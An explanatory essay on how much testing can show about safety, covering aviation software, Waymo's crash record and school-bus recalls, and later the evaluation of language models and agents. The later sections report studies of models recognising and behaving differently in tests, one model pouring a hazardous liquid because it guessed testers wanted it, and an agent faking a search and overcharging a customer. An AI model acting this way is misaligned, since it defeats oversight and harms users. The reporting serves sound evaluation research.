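The 15,000 approaches that the sign detector needed came from this formula, n = 3/p. When the failure rate p is per hour, n is a number of hours. A target of one failure in a thousand flight hours takes 3,000 hours, which one airliner can fly in about a year. A target of one in a billion takes three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 1,000 years. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement from 3/p to 4.7/p.

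The target failure rate of one in a billion per hour is meaningful even though nobody can test for it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, this target is not excessive for one of them.

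In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait would be 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

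They also examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from debugging, since a program usually fails less often after each repair. In an experiment they used, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent in a program's first version to 0.08 percent in its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach one failure in a billion hours after about 17 repairs. But rare bugs appear last, and finding the seventeenth alone would take about 22 billion tests, or 42 years of testing at 1,000 times normal speed, even for a slow program that handles one input a minute. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the records of a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold.

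The other shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate, the chance of system failure could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100 per hour. Testers could establish independence only by measuring how often versions fail together, which is as hard as testing the whole system against its target failure rate. Experiments have found that separately written programs do fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Neural networks trained on the same photographs probably fail on some of the same inputs too.

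### What a clean record predicts

A 95 percent bound tells an assessor how bad the system could be. An operator may care more about the chance that next year will also be free of failures. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this for an observer who knows nothing about the system except its record. If the failure rate is constant and the observer at first treats every possible rate as equally likely, then after t₀ hours without a failure

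P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000, a 91 percent chance of lasting another 100 and a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing.

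The starting assumption is open to challenge, because nobody really thinks an aircraft computer is as likely to fail a thousand times an hour as once in a thousand hours. Littlewood and Strigini therefore also give a formula for observers with prior beliefs. In its simplest form, a favourable belief counts as b extra hours of failure-free operation, and the expression becomes

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t).

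An assessor who can test a system for only 1,000 hours, but wants an even chance that it will run for another million without failure, needs b to be 999,000. The assessor must therefore have nearly all of the final confidence before the test begins.

The assessor then has to say where that confidence came from. The developer's past successes can justify only some of it. Under a similar assumption of initial ignorance, a method that has succeeded in n projects out of n has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next. After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target, even if the projects were alike and somebody checked whether each one met its target.

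People have since drawn opposite conclusions from these results. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that some engineers cite the results to defend the existing approach to aviation software. These engineers argue that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, certifiers are right to ask for good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, and argue that certifiers should admit that confidence is limited, or openly accept a less demanding target early in a system's life, so that the public can debate the risk.

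They also deny setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers now allow far more simulated tests, which moves the limit. As the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers are correct.

### Driverless cars and prior evidence

An acceptable failure rate is easier to demonstrate for cars than for aircraft because human drivers crash fairly often. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

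The RAND calculation leaves out anything learned before the cars went on the road. Conservative Bayesian inference uses some of that earlier knowledge, but only beliefs the assessor can defend. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and assessors can rarely justify one. In the conservative version, they state one or two beliefs, consider every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs, and use the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

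Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied this method to road testing in 2019. Suppose that simulation, track tests and design reviews have made an assessor 90 percent confident that a car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor makes no claim about how the other 10 percent of probability is spread. The least favourable arrangement puts the 90 percent exactly at a hundredth of the human rate, and the 10 percent just above the human rate, where a dangerous car would be hardest to tell from a safe one. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is then

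aA / (aA + (1 − a)B), where A = (1 − ε)ⁿ and B = (1 − h)ⁿ.

Here a is the prior confidence of 0.9, h is the human rate and ε is a hundredth of h. A is the chance that the safe car would produce such a record, and B is the chance that the dangerous car would. Reaching 95 percent confidence takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. The answer depends heavily on a.

| Prior confidence in a rate at most a hundredth of the human one | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
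|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |

An assessor who starts with 50 percent confidence gains almost nothing from the prior evidence, while one who starts with 95 percent needs no road testing. This gives a manufacturer a strong incentive to argue about the starting confidence, so a certifier should check how much the conclusion changes when that confidence drops by ten percentage points.

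Prior evidence reduces the mileage this method requires while the record has no deaths, but a single death during the test can raise the requirement well above the classical one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) adapts a scenario from earlier work on road testing in which the assessor also assumes that failures can't be rarer than about one in 10¹⁵. With one death, the method then requires about 1.6 billion miles in total, compared with 435 million under the classical calculation. This is because, under the least favourable prior, a safe car would be so safe that a death should almost never happen, so one death is strong evidence that the car isn't safe.

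### Logs that omit the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad asked what happens when the operating log is vague. Their example is a monitor in a driverless car that checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when the plan was safe (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous plan (a miss). Some logs record only that a failure occurred, not which kind.

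Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who always assumes the worst isn't necessarily safe with such a log. Suppose the assessor believes that false alarms and missed dangers together can't be rarer than some tiny probability, but sets no lower limit on either alone. If the monitor then fails once and the log records only a "failure", the assessor's confidence drops but recovers after enough further successes. If the log records a "false alarm", confidence drops to zero and never recovers. This is because the least favourable prior can now be one in which a good monitor never raises false alarms and fails only by missing dangers, so a single false alarm proves that this monitor isn't good.

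The assessor with the vague log is therefore confident when an equally cautious colleague with better information would not be, which is why Salako and Muhammad call conclusions from such data dangerously optimistic. The extreme result depends on allowing one type of failure to be impossible, which few engineers would believe of a real monitor. If the assessor can defend a separate lower limit for each type, confidence can recover in both cases. With the road-testing figures above and a limit of one in 10¹⁵ for each type, knowing the type lengthens the required run by only about 5 percent.

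Manufacturers can avoid the problem by recording more from the start, including the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions. Analysts still have to decide which interventions were false alarms. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. They have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention, which depends partly on their model of how other drivers would have reacted.

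### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has the best-documented record of any such service. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study of that record from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. It compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas and years.

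Companies had to report even trivial contact with a driverless vehicle to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, whereas American drivers fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The three researchers therefore read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. At least two had to agree, and they counted doubtful cases as reportable. Of 372 crashes involving Waymo cars without a driver, they judged 64 reportable.

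| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent, but in San Francisco it was only 35 percent lower. The two crashes in Austin are almost no evidence of the rate there, because they are compatible with any rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

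The overall human figure reflects where people drive, but Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix. Re-weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city, in the same way as the error rates for fog, lowers the human figure from 4.06 to about 3.8 and the difference to 67 percent, so the mix of cities hardly matters. The mix of streets within each city could still affect the comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes, and nobody has published the mileage needed to correct for this.

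The judgements about which crashes to count, which look like the study's weakest point, would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes instead of 64. To bring Waymo up to that rate, the researchers would need to have wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 incidents they left out. Police involvement is a rough check on their judgements. Across all the companies in the data, the reports mentioned it in 68 percent of the crashes the researchers judged reportable and 16 percent of those they excluded.

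The record is much less informative about deaths. Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in the period. The human drivers were involved in 4,895, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and have a one in three chance of none. By the 3/p rule, Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to support the claim that its cars have a lower rate than human drivers.

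Waymo's driverless cars had a rate of injury crashes 81 percent lower than that of human drivers, but nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to hurt. The data exclude freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate, and other companies, which don't publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues also point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower rate doesn't by itself mean a car is safe. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

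Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. In November 2026 the company claimed 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns*. The independent study also had favourable results, but it did not test the 95 percent figure.

### Stopped school buses

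American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one. By early December, the school district in Austin had documented 19 more cases, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

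Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles that month. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature meant to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo traced 12 citations and no collisions to this behaviour. It installed a correction on every vehicle between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall.

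Austin's school district reported a twentieth citation for Waymo by 1 December and said it came after the correction, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving nearby while children were boarding and leaving buses, but the company refused.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, gives preliminary findings on a later case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. Several human drivers went past. The car sent a message asking a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove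 past while the stop arms were still out. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people.

Correcting the August fault could not have prevented this, because a person gave the wrong answer. Evaluating the driving software alone would also have missed the error. Waymo's service includes its remote staff, so evidence about its safety has to include how often they are wrong. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

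On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA says most of the incidents it has identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA will look for the causes of these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

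Neither statement shows whether the correction worked. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and much more time has passed since, so most of the violations could fall after the correction even if they had become rarer. Waymo's reply is fairly good evidence that they did become rarer. The company received the 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it, so violations could have occurred even in a period without citations.

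### How both records can be true

The IIHS data end in December 2024, eight months before the release that caused the first violations. But even an up-to-date crash rate would hardly have shown the problem. In late 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, or about 17 million in the two months that the faulty release was in wide use. At the rate in the IIHS study, they would have had about 22 reportable crashes in that time. There were no collisions at school buses, and one would have raised the total only to 23, well within ordinary variation.

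The crash rate averages over all driving, most of which takes place away from school buses. It supports the claim that Waymo vehicles had fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the four cities, over those years and on those kinds of road. The bus incidents support a different claim, that particular versions of the service failed to follow a rule that protects children, and neither claim depends on the other being true.

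According to Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, argues that people should judge the technology on millions of miles of data rather than on a viral video or an isolated incident. He is right if the choice is between human drivers and Waymo's cars as a whole. A city that banned the cars because of the bus incidents might well end up with more injuries. But the incidents weren't isolated. One person passing a school bus is little evidence about other drivers, whereas every Waymo car with the August release had the same fault.

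Regulators can also act on violations before anyone is hurt, whereas collisions at school buses would change the crash rate only after children had been injured. The public counts don't include how many stopped buses the cars met. Twenty violations in 200 encounters would be alarming, but 20 in 200,000 might be better than human drivers manage. Waymo said in December 2025 that its correction had already made the cars better than people in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A count of encounters would let others check that claim.

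### What an earlier version's record is worth

Waymo's 50 million miles also span four years of software development. A strict assessor would restart the count after every update. At two million miles a week, a version would have to run unchanged for well over a year to reach the 136 million miles required for a claim about fatal crashes. No company would or should leave known faults uncorrected for that long.

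A total of miles driven under different software releases cannot by itself show that the current release is reliable. NPR reports that NHTSA cited Waymo's more than 100 million miles as one reason to think that earlier violations at school buses were likely. According to Waymo's recall report, the behaviour appeared only with the August release. If so, the earlier miles could not have revealed the fault, because it did not yet exist. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. We can be confident that a changed program is as reliable as before only if we are confident that the change introduced no new fault.

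How much of the old record carries over depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident that the old version meets its target and 90 percent confident that the new one is no worse. The new version misses the target only if at least one of these beliefs is wrong. The probability of that is at most 5 + 10 = 15 percent, so the assessor can be at least 85 percent confident in the new version. Another 100 million miles with the old version could raise that to 90 percent at most. Beyond that point, only evidence about the change itself, or miles with the new version, will help.

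Salako and Muhammad describe recent work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who extended conservative Bayesian inference to cases where an assessor has reasons to believe that a change was an improvement. Safe operation before the change then counts toward the claim made afterwards. The assessor must get those reasons from another source. For a small change to conventional code, engineers may be able to show that the rest of the program is unaffected. Retraining a network can change its response to any input, so engineers can rarely make that argument.

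Developers can also replay recorded journeys through the new version. The recorded outcomes still apply as long as the new version makes the same decisions as the old one, but once it decides differently, the recording no longer shows what would have happened, because other drivers would have reacted to a different movement. Replay is therefore good for finding situations where an update changes the car's decisions, but much weaker at showing that the new decisions are safe. Replaying earlier encounters with school buses might have exposed the August fault, but only if somebody had checked whether the cars stayed stopped.

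### Staged deployment

Since some evidence can come only from use, developers often release a new version to a few vehicles first and expand if nothing goes wrong. The formula for a clean record gives a rough guide to how fast they can expand. A stage one-ninth as long as all the operation so far has a 90 percent chance of passing without a failure, even with no other evidence. A company that starts with one million clean miles would reach 100 million after 44 such stages.

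But the chance of getting through all 44 without a failure is only 1 percent. Dividing the driving into stages limits how many vehicles are running the new version when a failure occurs and gives the company a chance to stop, but it doesn't make a failure less likely. Stronger evidence beforehand improves the odds. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping, which starts from a defensible prior belief and calculates a cautious lower limit on the chance of failure-free operation over a limited period ahead. As safe operation accumulates, the limit rises and the company can justify a larger stage.

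The benefit depends on noticing problems quickly. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known bus incident on 22 September 2025, about a week after the August release went into wide use. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the last vehicle received the correction on 17 November. The fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

A company can also limit where its cars drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes what happened after Waymo's driverless service expanded to freeways, which the IIHS data exclude. In April 2026 six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the service handled planned closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began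 updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. The seven cars entering closed lanes in one day also show why a fleet's miles aren't independent trials, since many cars with the same software can meet the same roadworks.

Miles are often the wrong unit for deciding when a stage has lasted long enough. To show with 95 percent confidence that a new version wrongly passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation. A stage held in July would include hardly any, even if the cars drove many miles, because most schools are closed then.

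## Test evidence for general-purpose models and agents

Developers of general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no list of the situations in which their models will be used, because people type whatever they like. The same model may explain a tax form to one user and write a wedding speech for another. Waymo's engineers, by contrast, can describe a situation such as a stopped school bus and count how often their cars encounter it.

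Pai's formula for the failure probability, Σ e(x) · P(x), is hard to apply to such a model. Nobody knows P(x), the probability of each input, before release, and it changes as people find new uses. No stated operating domain limits which inputs the sum must cover. The formula also requires every answer to be either right or wrong, which is what e(x) records. A tester can mark an answer about the deadline for registering to vote in Michigan, but several different answers to "Should I leave my job?" may be reasonable. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. A tester has to ask each question many times to estimate how often the model fails.

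The model's behaviour also depends on what the developer adds to it. Most chatbots run with standing instructions that users do not see, and many can use tools such as web search. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent that can delete files can do damage that the same model could not do in a plain conversation.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, identify two more problems for certifiers. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, so nobody can list them all in the requirements. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not control when that model changes, which makes it hard to keep the tested version in service.

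### Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

Much of the published evidence about language models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Construct validity is a bigger concern for benchmarks of "reasoning" or "safety" than it was for the sign detector, because nobody can observe either quality as directly as a missed sign.

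*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 experts reading the papers. About 78 percent of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 percent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also left out tests that companies publish without peer review, which may be better or worse.

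In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them and comparing how each benchmark ranked the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content often failed this check, with correlations near or below zero.

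One widely used bias benchmark, BBQ, contains questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may have absorbed a stereotype, or it may reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a new model.

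Weak agreement between bias benchmarks does not prove that the benchmarks are bad, since a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. Either way, a good score on one bias benchmark is little evidence about bias in general, so a certifier should ask for a test of the specific behaviour in the specific use. For example, an employer who wants a model to screen job applications could test whether changing the applicant's name changes the decision.

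### Contamination and missing error bars

Developers train language models on a large share of the public web, which includes many published test questions with their answers. This contamination is a form of the data leakage described earlier, but it is harder to rule out because the training text is enormous and usually secret. If a model can answer 60 percent of new questions and has memorised the answers to 30 percent of a test, it will score 72 percent on that test (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72).

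About 43 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review reused data from earlier benchmarks, which makes contamination more likely. They note that models did significantly better on GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, than on newly written problems of the same kind. They recommend keeping some questions private and adding a "canary string", a unique run of characters that helps developers find the test in their training data and remove it. However, testers who run private questions through a company's service still send them to that company.

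Only 16 percent of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. If two models answer 80 and 84 percent of 200 questions correctly, the 95 percent interval for each score extends about five points either way, so the difference could easily be luck. About 17 percent of the benchmarks randomly sampled at least some of their questions. For the others, it is often unclear what larger set of questions the score represents.

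### Models that recognise tests

A sign detector processes a given photograph the same way in certification as in service, but some language models can detect that they are probably being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, good test results may not predict good behaviour in use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which from real use. The AUC, the measure used earlier for the sepsis model, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model may never consider the question unless asked. That holds only if the models answered honestly, which the study did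 not check.

Developers also count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in some tests for scheming. Later that year, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. The company explained that the model showed many clear signs of recognising the scenarios, so its behaviour there might not represent what it would do in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025).

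A model that mentions tests less often may be no less aware of them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures for two successive Claude models. When the institute asked them afterwards, the older model identified 12.5 percent of the tests and the newer one 45.5 percent. But the rate at which they mentioned, unprompted, that they were being tested fell from 11 to 2.3 percent.

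It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) describes safety tests of language models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. Awareness may have made it more careful, but an obvious hazard could also make a scenario easier to recognise as a test and to refuse. In another episode, a model concluded that it was in a simulated test, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a hazardous liquid, and poured it.

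Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change a model's reasoning. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites one in which removing a model's thoughts about being tested could make it take more covert actions. Li and colleagues point out that the effect can also go the other way, because a model may behave worse if it believes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

Tests can greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.2 percent. Running more of the same tests will only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

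### More realistic tests and internal activity

One remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The method uses a random sample of recent use in place of the unknown P(x), which is close to what Nessler and colleagues asked for.

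The simulated conversations were much harder to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of the runs in conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5 percent of real conversations. Its rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

OpenAI also compared its forecasts with what happened after release. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. It was less good at estimating the actual rates, and for GPT-5.4 its estimates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst error was for cases in which a model used the web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had done a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, mostly because the simulated setting differed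 from the real one.

The method can also miss rare harms. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. And outsiders don't have access to recent ChatGPT conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for the private data.

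Another remedy is to look for signs of test awareness inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models it studied. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, internal activity suggested that Claude Mythos Preview considered it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. These methods can reveal awareness that doesn't appear in a model's output, but a classifier may be detecting something simpler, such as an exam-like format.

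Researchers can also suppress the internal signal and repeat the test. A large change in behaviour would be a good reason to distrust the original result. If behaviour changes little, the reassurance is weaker, because the suppression may have missed part of the signal. The modified model also differs from the one people will use.

### The version tested and the version in use

The tested version of a chatbot includes its instructions, tools, filters and settings as well as its weights. This mattered in a dispute before the American midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 percent of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent of answers contained errors that could mislead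 a voter. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones when asked about a congressional district in Michigan.

Anthropic replied that the testers had partly used its developer interface, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The objection is reasonable in principle because, according to Anthropic, Claude can find current election information when web search is on but otherwise relies on training data that end at a fixed date. The nonprofit said it had compared the developer interface with the web version in a separate internal study and found similar results.

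NPR gives no figures from that comparison, so readers can't judge how similar the results were. Still, the testers say they made the comparison, while Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been missing. Either side could run a small test to check. If the web version's safeguards halved an error rate of one in three, asking each version about 100 independent questions would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Until somebody publishes such a test, the one-in-three figure is good evidence about the tested setup and moderate evidence about the version most voters use.

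A Meta spokesman had already made this argument in 2024, calling a similar test "meaningless" because it did not match what people normally see (Fortune, 2024). Products can also change during a test. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI search began to replace written answers with lists of links partway through a study of voting questions.

A product's score sometimes includes the work of more than one model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safeguards passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8 percent of the tasks in one tester's index, which counted the older model's answers toward the score. Another tester published two sets of scores, one including those answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. The first set describes what a user gets, and the second shows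 how much of the work Fable 5 did itself.

### From one agent to a team

Companies increasingly have several agents divide up a task. Testing each agent alone may not show how safely the team will act. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who leave it to others to help. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

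Suppose, for illustration, that an agent working alone catches a dangerous mistake 90 percent of the time. If five agents each checked as carefully and independently, all five would miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if each relied on the others and its own chance of catching the mistake fell to 20 percent, all five would miss it in 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, of cases, more than three times as often as one agent alone.

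In the experiments, group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Tests therefore need to cover how a team is organised. If a company removes the safety lead, the earlier results no longer support a claim about the team, even though the remaining agents have the same weights.

### Checking the whole run

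An agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, proposes a way to combine evidence about trajectories, the full sequences of messages and actions in a run. He illustrates it with 456 recorded runs in which an agent handled a simulated customer's mobile phone problems, adding four methods of checking one at a time.

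| Method added | What it examines | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own score | Whether the final result was right | 231 |
| Rule checker | Whether the agent followed 19 written rules | 391 |
| Support check | Whether what the agent had seen justified certain actions | 401 |
| Early-warning monitor | Whether the run resembled earlier failures | 407 |

One rule forbade the agent from restoring a phone line after seeing that the contract had ended. The rule applied in 32 runs and the agent broke it in 30, but the benchmark counted 22 of those 30 runs as successes. In another run, the agent broke no rule. It read twice that a customer had plenty of data left, told the customer so, and then charged the customer two dollars for more data.

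Not all of the 407 flagged runs were dangerous. Many involved a skipped diagnostic step, and four of the rules relied on information about the fault that the agent did not have. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the counts are weak evidence about current agents. Huang's account of what each kind of evidence can support is the more lasting contribution.

A "gate", a program that checks each action before it happens, can give an exact guarantee. When Huang replayed the 30 forbidden restorations through a gate, it blocked them all. The guarantee holds only if every such action passes through the gate and the gate keeps a record of what the agent has seen. It also applies only to the system with the gate. A replay cannot show what the agent would have done after being blocked.

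Counting violations in test runs supports weaker claims. In 456 runs, the agent never broke the rule against making two tool calls in one message, but those runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks. Huang treats the tasks as the independent units and calculates, with 95 percent confidence, that the true violation rate is at most 2.6 percent. This bound would apply only to tasks drawn from the same distribution, which nobody has specified.

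Huang does not count the 49 unflagged runs as evidence of compliance, because each method checks only for its own kind of failure. For example, nobody had written a rule against misleading a customer with selected true facts, so all four methods could miss that failure.

All of this depends on good records. In *DEMM-Bench*, Solozobov (2026) rightly argues that a log can exist without containing enough information to reconstruct who authorised a decision and why. In 64 artificial cases, checking only whether a log existed led to the evidence being wrongly judged sufficient 75 percent of the time. That figure reflects how he built the cases, so it isn't an estimate for real companies.

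### Evidence that expires

In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked whether current methods could support such promises. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight underlying assumptions, all of which agents weaken. These include the assumptions that testers can specify the inputs, that behaviour is repeatable and that old evidence stays valid.

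An agent that keeps notes from its work is a different system a week after the test, even if nobody has updated it. Wiping the notes would restore the tested version but remove much of what makes the agent useful.

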